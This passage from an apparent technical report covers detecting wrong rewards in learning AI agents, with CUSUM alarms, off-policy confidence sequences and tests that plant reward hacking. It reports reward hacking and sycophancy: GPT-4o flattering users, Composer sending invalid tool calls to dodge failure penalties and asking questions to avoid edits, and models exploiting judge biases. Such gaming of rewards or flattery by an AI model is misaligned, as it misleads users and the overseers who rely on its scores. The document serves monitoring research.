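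Counting words only works for behaviour marked by a particular word. Another language model can classify vaguer behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used this method on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. About one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. The classifier came within one step of human reviewers' ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four steps. Rates of moderate or severe risk ranged from about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle to under 1% of those about software, so an overall average could hide a serious problem.

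The researchers think their count of actual harm is probably too low, because a person who regrets taking the advice may never come back to mention it. A count like this is better for spotting a change between two versions than for estimating how much harm there is.

Finding the right thing to count is harder. One way is to search the log for whatever the reward seems to favour. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, did something similar in training runs. They showed a language model a selection of high- and low-reward outputs, asked it to describe what the reward was for, and kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. For the support agent, the description might be "sounds sympathetic". A person would still have to decide whether that is what the company wants.

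#### A frozen comparison group

If the share of problems solved falls from 44% to 41%, the agent may have got worse, or customers may have started to bring harder problems. Operators can tell which by continuing to serve some randomly chosen customers with an earlier, frozen version. Harder problems would affect both groups, so a difference in their solve rates is probably due to what the agent has learned since that version.

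If the learning is useful, customers in the frozen group miss the benefit. The frozen version also becomes a worse standard as the world changes. Even a poor learner might beat an agent that recommends last year's fixes, so operators should replace the frozen version from time to time and record when they do. A more basic weakness is that the comparison can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. The support agent would beat its frozen version, 0.65 to 0.63, if operators compared only thumbs-up. Meta's test would also have looked like a clear success if the team had compared only hearts.

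#### A rescored log

Operators can also apply inverse propensity scoring, described earlier, to a different reward to see how much the choice of policy depends on a debatable weight. If the reward were thumbs-up plus $w$ times solved problems, A would average $0.55+0.60w$ and B would average $0.65+0.40w$. These are equal at $w=0.5$, so anyone who thinks a solved problem is worth more than half a thumbs-up should prefer A, even if they disagree about the exact value.

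How well this check works depends on what is wrong with the reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes three kinds of mistake. The reward may have the right components with the wrong weights, which is the easiest mistake to check for in a log. It may measure the goal with the wrong quantity, such as thumbs-up ratings instead of solved problems, and then the log helps only if it also contains a better quantity. Or it may cover too few cases, for example by counting only customers who write in English, and then the evidence about everyone else is missing. The alternative reward is also a guess, so it may be wrong.

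Meta's team scored fresh replies with a second reward model, trained on expert judgements of helpfulness. The score fell by 4% with the lower weight on hearts and by 16% with the higher one, even though the training reward included helpfulness with a weight of 0.7. These drops agreed with the count of goodbyes and gave a second reason to avoid the higher weight.

Monitoring an agent's stated reasoning is a weak substitute for any of these checks. In Yan and Hewitt's training runs, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited a wrong reward.

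### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a model trained on a wrong reward reaching the public at large scale. GPT-4o was then a main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the clicks probably increased the flattery because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

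Before the release, the company ran several of the checks described above:

| Check | Result before release |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Count of flattering answers | None in the release process |

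The A/B test had a proper comparison group but measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which all depend on whether people like the model. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their tests weren't yet part of the release process. The only remaining check was the experts, who were uneasy about the update. None of them named flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

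OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The company watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The problem was recognised about three days after the rollout began and removed after about five. The time to detection depends on whether the testers' unease counts as a correct report. If it does, somebody had noticed before the first ordinary user was affected, and the delay came from not acting on it. I would count it only in part, since "slightly off" doesn't tell anyone what to fix.

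OpenAI has since said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in how it uses feedback. That weighting addresses flattery that people tire of, but it may do less about flattery they keep enjoying.

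A company could use a later method to count such behaviour before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes collecting a new model's responses in simulated deployment, auditing them for unfamiliar problems, and estimating how common the known ones will be. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, the estimates were informative about the rates seen in real use, though the researchers made three of the four sets of estimates after the fact.

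### Composer's broken calls and cautious questions

Cursor's Composer learned two unwanted habits from live use. Jackson and colleagues found that one was deliberately sending an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail at a task. The engineers originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer avoided the bad reward for failing. Presumably, each failure with valid calls made the model less likely to try such a task again, while nothing made it less likely to send an invalid call. The engineers fixed this by keeping these examples and scoring them as failures.

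An update record that lists excluded data and the reason for each exclusion would show this kind of fault, because the number of exclusions would rise. The average reward might even improve, because the hardest tasks would drop out of the average.

The second habit was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to people's code. It learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, as this is often the right thing to do. But a quirk in the reward made it always advantageous to ask more questions, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. The engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the edit rate.

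This check counted a specific behaviour, and it worked because a coding agent's edit rate is an obvious thing to plot. The fall didn't prove that anything was wrong, since users might have started sending vaguer requests. The engineers had to look at what Composer was doing and judge for themselves how often it should ask questions.

Cursor doesn't say when either fault began, when someone noticed it, or how many versions went out in between. At the fastest release pace, a fault that lasted two days would have affected nine or ten versions. The case shows that monitoring can catch a wrong reward in a live product, but not how quickly.

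Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports further shortcuts in a later version. In one training task, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted function but instead recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring tools, but they occurred during training on synthetic tasks, not in live use.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

A more recent case at OpenAI was harmless but took far longer to explain. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar with them. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, increases that didn't seem alarming at the time.

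The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split the count by user group. People who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everyone else. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

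OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it showed the same behaviour, and the company had to add an instruction against it to its coding product. The behaviour was easy to count, but the explanation came several months after the first clear sign because it took that long to decide that the count mattered.

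The reward applied only to the nerdy style, but the habit also spread beyond it. As mentions of goblins became more common in training with the nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. People who never chose the nerdy personality would therefore have made a poor comparison group, because they were using the same model. A comparison group needs to use a model with the old weights.

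### Do real users expose a wrong reward?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, since it can exploit every step that turns users' behaviour into a reward. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and won't put up with a tool that doesn't help, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score. "If our reward truly captures what users want", they write, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

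OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows what happens when the recorded reward doesn't match the intended outcome. Real users tried the model before release, and OpenAI went ahead because they approved of it.

I think the main difference is what users can see when they give feedback. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and they can easily tell whether code runs. A person whose bad decision ChatGPT has praised may not find out it was bad until months later, if ever. The support agent falls in between, because B's customers find out within the week, but after the 24 hours in which the system waits for a click. Feedback on code can also miss problems, because an edit can work today and cause a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

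However, Naveed and Fain found that people rated the openly flattering assistants no higher than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. So rewarding approval may not always make a model more flattering. It may just leave the model's existing agreeableness in place and penalise attempts to correct it.

Cursor's two examples also support its claim less than they seem to. In both, the reward missed what users wanted. In one, the engineers had discarded the examples with broken calls, and in the other, the reward ignored edits that Composer should have made but didn't. Somebody had to notice the falling edit rate and change the reward by hand. Similarly, OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem with GPT-4o, which the company recognised within days of releasing the model to everyone. Real use does seem to expose a wrong reward, but the evidence may appear in signals the agent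 doesn't learn from.

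## Setting alarms: speed of detection against false alarms

A measure that isn't part of the agent's reward is only useful if somebody notices a change in it early enough to act. A sensitive alarm detects changes quickly but is often wrong, so staff soon stop answering it. A less sensitive alarm lets harm go on for longer. Operators can't avoid this trade-off, but they can calculate how long each setting would take to detect a change and how often it would raise a false alarm.

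### Where the time goes

The time to detection runs from the onset of a fault to the first correct alarm or report. In practice somebody also has to believe the alarm, so it helps to split the total into three parts:

$$T = T_{\text{outcome}} + T_{\text{evidence}} + T_{\text{triage}}$$

If operators want to know whether a customer's problem is still solved after a week, they have to wait seven days for the outcome, and more audits can't shorten this wait. Gathering evidence lasts until there are enough outcomes to tell a fault from bad luck. Triage, the time people need to decide that the alarm is real and matters, can take the longest. It did with ChatGPT's goblins, which OpenAI had counted months before it found the cause.

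### Why daily testing raises too many false alarms

Suppose operators audit 100 randomly chosen support cases a day. They use each day's cases to test whether the solved rate has fallen below its usual 0.50, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the solved rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%.

If each test uses all the data since launch, false alarms still accumulate, but more slowly, because consecutive tests share most of their data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes/no data with a constant rate and recalculated an ordinary 90% confidence bound as the data came in. The share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%. Splitting the 10% among all the planned tests would be valid, but it ignores the overlap in the data and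 makes real changes harder to detect.

Sequential methods set the error limit for the whole monitoring period. Some limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Others allow for eventual false alarms but keep the average time between them, called the average run length, above a set minimum. For a service with no planned end date, the average run length is usually the more practical target.

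### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, guarantees an average run length. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It compares two descriptions of the data, one for normal operation and one for the change that operators want to catch. If $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ are the probabilities of an outcome $x$ under each, case $i$ contributes the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell_i = \ln\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

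This is positive if the outcome is more likely after the change. If the change came just before case $j$, the evidence for it is the sum of the contributions from $j$ onwards. Nobody knows $j$, so CUSUM takes the largest sum over all possible starting points, or zero if every sum is negative:

$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{1\le j\le t}\sum_{i=j}^{t}\ell_i\Big) = \max(0,\ S_{t-1}+\ell_t), \qquad S_0=0$$

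The second form holds because the best starting point for the sum up to $t$ is either the previous best or $t$ itself. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Because the sum resets at zero, a long run of good results can't offset a later decline.

Suppose the support agent has been giving the fix (A) and the reassurance (B) equally often, so it solves 0.50 of problems. An update then makes it give everyone B, and the solved rate falls to 0.40. Each unsolved case adds $\ln(0.60/0.50)=0.182$ to the sum, and each solved case subtracts 0.223. If three of the first four cases are unsolved, with the solved one in third place, the sum goes 0.18, 0.36, 0.14, 0.32. Two solved cases would then bring it back to zero. Before the change, the average contribution is −0.020 per case, so the sum stays near zero. After the change it is

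$$0.6\times0.182-0.4\times0.223\approx0.020$$

The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. Let $L_i=e^{\ell_i}$, which is 1.2 for an unsolved case and 0.8 for a solved one. While the solved rate is 0.50, $L_i$ averages exactly 1, and so does the product of any run of these factors. Now let $R_t$ be the sum of the products from every starting point up to $t$. It has $t$ terms, so its average is $t$. By a standard result on fair games, the same balance holds at the time $T$ of a false alarm, so $\mathbb{E}[R_T]=\mathbb{E}[T]$. But the largest product in $R_T$ is at least $e^h$ when the alarm goes off, and therefore

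$$\mathbb{E}[T]\ge e^h$$

With $h=\ln 10{,}000=9.21$, false alarms come on average no more than once per 10,000 audited cases. Detection takes about $9.21/0.020 = 460$ cases. At 100 audits a day, that adds 4.6 days to the seven-day wait, so the alarm comes 11.6 days after the update.

The bound is very cautious here. By a standard approximation, the true average run before a false alarm is about 600,000 cases. If the assumed rates are right, a threshold of about 5.1 would allow one false alarm per 10,000 cases and detect the fall after about 220 cases. Operators should simulate their own alarm before relying on a lower threshold like this.

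### Fewer audits, slower declines and rare problems

The table shows how the delay changes if operators halve the audits, or if the solved rate falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.40 over 20 days. All delays assume the same threshold of 9.21 and no chance variation.

| Decline | Audits per day | Days to gather evidence | Days including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 100 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Sudden | 50 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
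| Over 20 days | 100 | 19.6 | 26.6 |
| Over 20 days | 50 | 24.2 | 31.2 |

Halving the number of audits doubles the time needed to gather evidence of a sudden fall, but also doubles the guaranteed average time between false alarms, from 100 days to 200. A gradual decline is slow to detect even with many audits, because the sum does not trend upward until the solved rate drops below 0.45, which takes ten days.

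If the rate fell to 0.45 and stayed there, the alarm would go off only through chance variation, after about 2,200 cases on average. The same would happen if the normal rate had always been 0.45 and operators had mistakenly recorded it as 0.50. They would then get a false alarm about every three weeks, so they need a good sample to estimate the baseline too.

Rare problems take far more audits to detect. If one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, it takes about 3,000 random audits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. At 100 audits a day, that takes a month, which is a good reason to use an automatic classifier and have people check the conversations it flags.

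*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines many labels from a model with a few from people. The method averages the model's labels, then corrects that average by the difference between human and model labels on the cases that have both. In one test, the researchers gave a question-answering model harder questions from step 200 onwards, with one human label and 15 model labels per step. The average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. This modest gain grew with a better labelling model. For the support agent, this method would reduce the number of audits needed, but the correction would still depend on outcomes that take a week to arrive.

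### When the agent moves its own baseline

CUSUM assumes that the normal rate is known and constant, but a learning agent can change it with every update. If the support agent first improved to a solved rate of 0.60 and then fell back to 0.50, the alarm above would not go off, because its normal rate is set at 0.50. Estimating a new baseline after every update can hide a gradual decline, because an agent that loses one percentage point per update would never be far below its latest baseline.

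Operators therefore need a comparison that the agent can't shift, such as a frozen comparison group. The log can provide another. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, developed confidence sequences for estimating how well one policy would have done from data that another policy collected, even if the policy collecting the data is still learning. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t,U_t]$ for an unknown quantity $\theta$ with

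$$P(L_t\le\theta\le U_t \text{ for every } t)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The coverage guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only for one sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, operators can check the results after every case and stop whenever they like without losing that guarantee. The method also works for averages that change over time.

The support team could keep one confidence sequence for the solved rate that the first policy would have achieved so far, and another for the rate that the learning agent has achieved. An alarm would go off when the first policy's lower bound rose above the agent's upper bound. If each sequence had 97.5% confidence, the chance of ever raising a false alarm would be at most 5%. As with a frozen comparison group, harder problems alone would not trigger the alarm.

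The guarantee holds only if rewards have known limits and the agent's selection probabilities are correct, and nonzero for the options that the comparison policy would choose. Inverse propensity scoring has the same requirement for probabilities. Thompson sampling meets this requirement if the probabilities can be calculated. An agent that always takes the option with the highest upper confidence bound does not, because its past data fully determine its next choice, so all other options have zero probability.

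The method also assumes that earlier choices don't affect later customers or their outcomes. This may not hold in customer support, where a customer the agent reassured last week may return with the same problem. In that case, the intervals still describe the average result given the choices the agent actually made, but not what would have happened if the other policy had run from the start. If the agent has almost stopped choosing A, the interval for a policy that favours A will be wide.

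A simpler option is to run a separate CUSUM for each reply. The false-alarm bound holds if each factor $L_i$ averages at most 1 given everything that has happened before. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows this in a more general form. The bound therefore still holds if the agent's earlier results influence how often it chooses B, as long as B's normal solved rate stays the same. If the overall alarm goes off but neither of the separate ones does, this suggests that the mix of replies has changed.

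### When rewards in an episode are correlated

An alarm will go off too often if it treats rewards from the same episode as independent. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a conversation, and its rewards tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each of 100 conversations produces ten ratings, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two ratings in the same conversation. The 1,000 ratings then give only as much information about the average as about 180 independent ratings would ($1{,}000/(1+9\times0.5)$).

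Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, use these correlations to improve the test. They record a reference set of normal episodes and estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the reward at each step varies and how the steps move together. Their statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards $X$:

$$s=\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

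Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Steps with very noisy rewards get little weight. For example, suppose each episode has two steps whose rewards are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 100. If both rewards drop by the same small amount, detecting the drop equally well takes about 25 times as many episodes with the plain average as with the weighted sum, because noise from the second step obscures the drop in the first.

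The weighted test is the best possible one if the rewards follow a joint normal distribution and drop by the same amount at every step. To set its threshold, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, join them end to end and run the complete monitoring procedure on the combined series. They repeat this many times and choose the threshold that 5% of these artificial series cross.

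In simulated control tasks, this kept false alarms close to 5% per series of 30 or 50 episodes. The new tests detected increases in the penalty for movement in every run, usually within a few episodes. On a task of balancing a pendulum, a test of the plain average missed the change even when that penalty tripled. But the weighted test can fail if the rewards with the most weight rise slightly while the others fall, so the researchers recommend running it alongside standard tests.

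The false-alarm limit assumes that episodes are independent and that the agent doesn't change. In a plain-language summary of the work, Greenberg describes the intended sequence as training an agent, freezing it, testing it and then deploying it. Each update to a learning agent makes the reference set out of date. The test is therefore better suited to a frozen version of the agent kept for comparison, or to the period between two updates if that is long enough to collect new reference data. In one of the simulated tasks, 300 episodes were enough.

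### When most changes are harmless

An alarm that watches for any change will go off whenever customers start asking about a new product, even if the agent handles those questions well. Podkopaev and Ramdas test only for harm. Operators choose a loss, such as 1 for an unsolved problem and 0 for a solved one, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for how much the average loss may rise. The alarm goes off when

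$$L_t > U_0+\varepsilon$$

where $U_0$ is an upper confidence bound on the normal loss and $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average loss since monitoring began, valid at every $t$. If the confidence levels allow errors with probabilities $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_0+\delta_1$.

A test of this approach used an image classifier for handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions tested, only shifting the digit within the image consistently did enough harm to raise the alarm, although it would probably trouble people the least. An alarm based on how strange the images look could easily have missed this shift and gone off for less harmful distortions.

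The test needs a loss with known limits and independent cases, with true outcomes, possibly delayed, for at least some of them. It allows the environment to drift in any way but assumes a fixed model. It can be slow. Suppose operators estimate the support agent's normal unsolved rate of 0.50 from 1,000 cases. With Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest suitable bound, $U_0$ is about 0.54 at 95% confidence. Adding a tolerance of 0.05 puts the alarm level at 0.59, and confirming a rise to 0.60 with the same kind of bound would take more than 10,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas reduce this number by using tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the data. A larger baseline sample also reduces it.

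Averaging over all the data since launch also delays detection. If the unsolved rate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after 100 days, the average since launch doesn't reach 0.55 until day 200. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length of the combined procedure is at least $1/\delta$. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

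### False alarms across many charts

Operators split the charts described earlier by reply and user group, which produced 120 curves. If each curve raised a false alarm every 100 days on average, the team would get 1.2 false alarms a day.

Combining measures without counting their false alarms can make a monitor look better than it is. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) report in *The Informational Cost of Agency* that their company's monitor detected 89.3% of disturbances in a simulated running task, compared with 44.0% for monitoring the reward. It raised an alarm when any of four measures moved more than three standard deviations from its baseline. A normally distributed measure does this by chance about once in 370 readings, and each trial had about 700 readings after the disturbance. Chance alarms would cluster because the readings overlapped, but four measures still have more opportunities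 to raise one than a single measure does. The researchers didn't test for false alarms on separate undisturbed data, so it is unclear how many detections were real.

The simplest correction is to multiply the required run length by the number of charts. For 120 charts, this raises CUSUM's threshold from $\ln 10{,}000=9.2$ to $\ln 1{,}200{,}000=14.0$. Detection then takes about 700 cases instead of 460, which is a reasonable delay in exchange for cutting false alarms by a factor of 120. But each chart needs its own 700 cases, which may take months to collect for a small group.

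Operators may care more about the false discovery rate, the average share of reported charts on which nothing has changed. No method that eventually raises a false alarm can keep this rate low at every possible moment. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove this by considering a team that reports at the first alarm when nothing has changed, so that every chart it reports is a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, explains that insisting on strict control anyway makes the threshold keep rising, so a late change takes very long to detect.

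Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. Their procedure ranks $K$ charts by $e^{S}$ and reports the top $r$, where $r$ is the largest number for which all $r$ charts reach $K/(\alpha r)$. The false discovery rate is at most $\alpha$ times the expected monitoring time. With $\alpha=1/10{,}000$, a team that expects to report within 500 cases per chart has a false discovery rate of at most 5%. With 120 charts at the same $\alpha$, a single chart must reach a CUSUM value of 14.0 to be reported, but ten charts that rise together need to reach only 11.7 each. This is useful for learning agents, because a bad update often affects several groups at once. The charts don't have to be independent, but each one's false-alarm bound must hold given the data from all the others.

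### Deciding which alarms may wake someone

Even a well-set chart can give mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. If a chart gives a false alarm every 100 days and catches a real fault every 200 days, only a third of its alarms are real.

Whether that is good enough depends on what could happen before someone checks in the morning. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning*, apply similar reasoning to A/B tests at Amazon. They combine the accuracy of the decision, the cost of running the test longer and the test's effect on customers into a single score, and stop the test when stopping gives the best expected score. They argue that error limits designed for clinical trials are too cautious for a company that runs tens of thousands of mostly low-risk tests a year.

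Deciding whether an alarm should wake someone at night can be much simpler. Suppose the support agent serves 1,000 customers a day. If the share of problems it solves falls by ten percentage points, 100 more problems go unsolved each day, or about 33 in eight hours. If a third of alarms are real, waking someone who can fix the fault at once prevents about 11 unsolved problems on average. The alarm is also based on outcomes that are at least a week old, and eight more hours add only about 3% to an 11.6-day delay, so this alarm can wait until morning.

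A team can sort its measures as follows:

1. For each measure, write down what the person on call could do that night, such as blocking the next update. If there is nothing useful to do, send the alarm to the morning report.
2. Choose the smallest change worth acting on, and calculate the time to detection and the harm from waiting until morning. Let the alarm wake someone only if the expected harm outweighs the disturbance, counting the alarms that will be false.
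3. Set one limit on false alarms at night for the whole team, then divide it among the measures that may wake someone. If the limit is one in 100 days and there are four such measures, each gets one in 400 days. At 100 cases a day, this raises CUSUM's threshold from 9.2 to 10.6 and the delay from 460 to about 530 cases.
4. Put the remaining charts into a regular review, with a correction for their number.
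5. Before switching an alarm on, run it on logs from a period with no known faults. Resample whole conversations to create more test data, and count the false alarms.
6. Record when each alarm went off, when somebody confirmed or dismissed it, and when the fault began if that is known. If an alarm is usually wrong, raise its threshold or move it to the morning report.

For the support agent, the result might look like this:

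| Measure | When the evidence arrives | Who gets the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Selection probability outside its fixed limits | Immediately | Person on call |
| No thumbs-up clicks from one page | Within hours | Person on call, if an update is due before morning |
| Solved rate after seven days | After a week | Support team, next morning |
| Solved rate by reply and user group | After a week or more | Weekly review |

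## How quickly planted faults are found in controlled tests

The delays calculated in the previous section assume that a known rate falls by a known amount. To measure how quickly a monitor detects faults in practice, researchers have to plant some. They have done this mostly during training or in simulations, and only some of their tests involve a wrong reward.

### Why a test needs a known onset and a separate score

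Researchers know when a planted fault began, so they can measure the time to detection, and they can count the fault as missed if no alarm goes off. Reports of real incidents often leave out when the fault began, as Cursor's account of its coding agent Composer did, and they can't include faults that nobody noticed.

Testers also need a score, hidden from the monitor, that shows whether the fault did any harm. Suppose the support team makes ten changes to its test conversations, and only four of them lower the share of solved problems. An alarm that goes off all ten times catches the four harmful changes, but the other six alarms are needless. Without a record of solved problems, the team would count all ten alarms as correct.

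When the fault is a wrong reward, the onset is harder to date because the flaw may exist for a long time before the agent learns to exploit it. Researchers have to define the onset by a change in behaviour. In 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* used a separate score, the true reward. More recent tests add a dated onset, which researchers can compare with a detector's output.

### CHERRL: a reward with one known flaw

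Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL for this purpose. It imitates a common way of training language models on open-ended tasks, in which a second model acts as the judge and scores each answer against a list of criteria. Such judges often have hidden biases, such as giving higher scores to longer answers. In ordinary training several biases are mixed together and the true quality of an answer is unknown. CHERRL adds a single known bias to the judge's score:

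$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if another judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features are particular words (such as "empower"), kind closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. The researchers train the model on the sum and record both parts.

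They define the onset with two signals. The first is the average gap between the two rewards over the $N_t$ answers in training step $t$:

$$G(t)=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{biased}}(t,i)-J_{\text{clean}}(t,i)\big)$$

Since each answer with the feature adds 0.5 to the sum, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earned the bonus. The second signal, $M(t)$, is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut according to fixed text-matching rules. After averaging both signals over five neighbouring steps, the researchers take the first step at which both pass their thresholds:

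$$t_{\text{onset}}=\min\{t:\ \tilde G(t)\ge\Delta\ \text{ and }\ \tilde M(t)\ge m\}$$

Any choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the reference onset is the most common result across the 12 combinations of three values of $\Delta$ (from 0.08 to 0.12) and four values of $m$ (from 15% to 30%).

Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on eight combinations of task and feature. In two of them, the model never took up the shortcut. The table shows the other six, along with the estimates of two detectors that the next part describes:

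| Task | Rewarded feature | Reference onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Log-reading agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Kind closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | missed |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | missed |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
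| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | missed |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

The flaw was in the reward from the first step of every run, but the model took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting it. The model adopted shortcuts sooner when they tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so training for good answers initially discouraged self-praise. For the three features the model adopted earliest, the odds were about equal in successful and unsuccessful answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is worrying for operators because the shortcuts that spread fastest may be the ones that look most like good work.

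Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a benchmark of health questions from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the clean reward raised it to 47.4. But the definition of onset does not require the clean reward to stop rising, so the reference onset marks when the shortcut becomes common, which may be before it does any damage.

### Finding the onset from a training log

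Wang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could find the onset from data an operator would normally have: the prompts, answers, judging criteria and total score. Their detector is a language-model agent with tools for sampling answers, counting patterns and running code. It compares early answers with late ones to identify a likely shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at several steps, and then searches more closely where its frequency starts to rise.

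The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates were off by 120 steps in total. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, but its estimate still fell inside the range, because the change was gradual. Reading a log cost about five cents.

Two simpler monitors each missed three of the six runs. In both, a language model read three answers, with the reasoning behind them, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Giving one of them the score as well didn't help. On the three runs that each monitor caught, its total error was 217 steps without the score and 300 with it. These monitors judged each step separately, but a kind closing phrase is suspicious only when nearly every answer has one and earlier answers didn't.

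The agent's accuracy also depends on how thoroughly it searches. When it made very few tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the shortcut was most obvious. In one early trial with a different model, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps and placed the onset at step 631 instead of 116. A person reading the same log could easily make this mistake.

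These errors in steps measure how closely the onset was located, not how quickly the change was detected. The agent read the log of a finished run, so it could use answers from long after step 482 to decide that the change began there. Someone watching the run live would have had much less evidence at step 482. An estimate that is too early doesn't show fast detection either. The simple monitor named step 332 in a run with an onset of 478, which was closer to a false alarm because the shortcut had not yet taken hold.

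The test also covered only runs in which hacking occurred, so it did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without hacking. It scored the step the agent identified but not the agent's explanation. In the health run that rewarded particular words, the agent cited the right phrase as evidence but labelled the problem "length inflation", which would have led an operator who acted on that label to fix the wrong thing.

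### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run starts, when hacking will take over. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit a loophole, which is generally later than CHERRL's onset. Their method relies on a detector that can already recognise the hack.

The data come from 325 training runs on programming problems, with two kinds of loophole. For each problem, SimHack stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities, adjusts the probabilities as training would, and repeats. The adjustment rules come from a few real runs.

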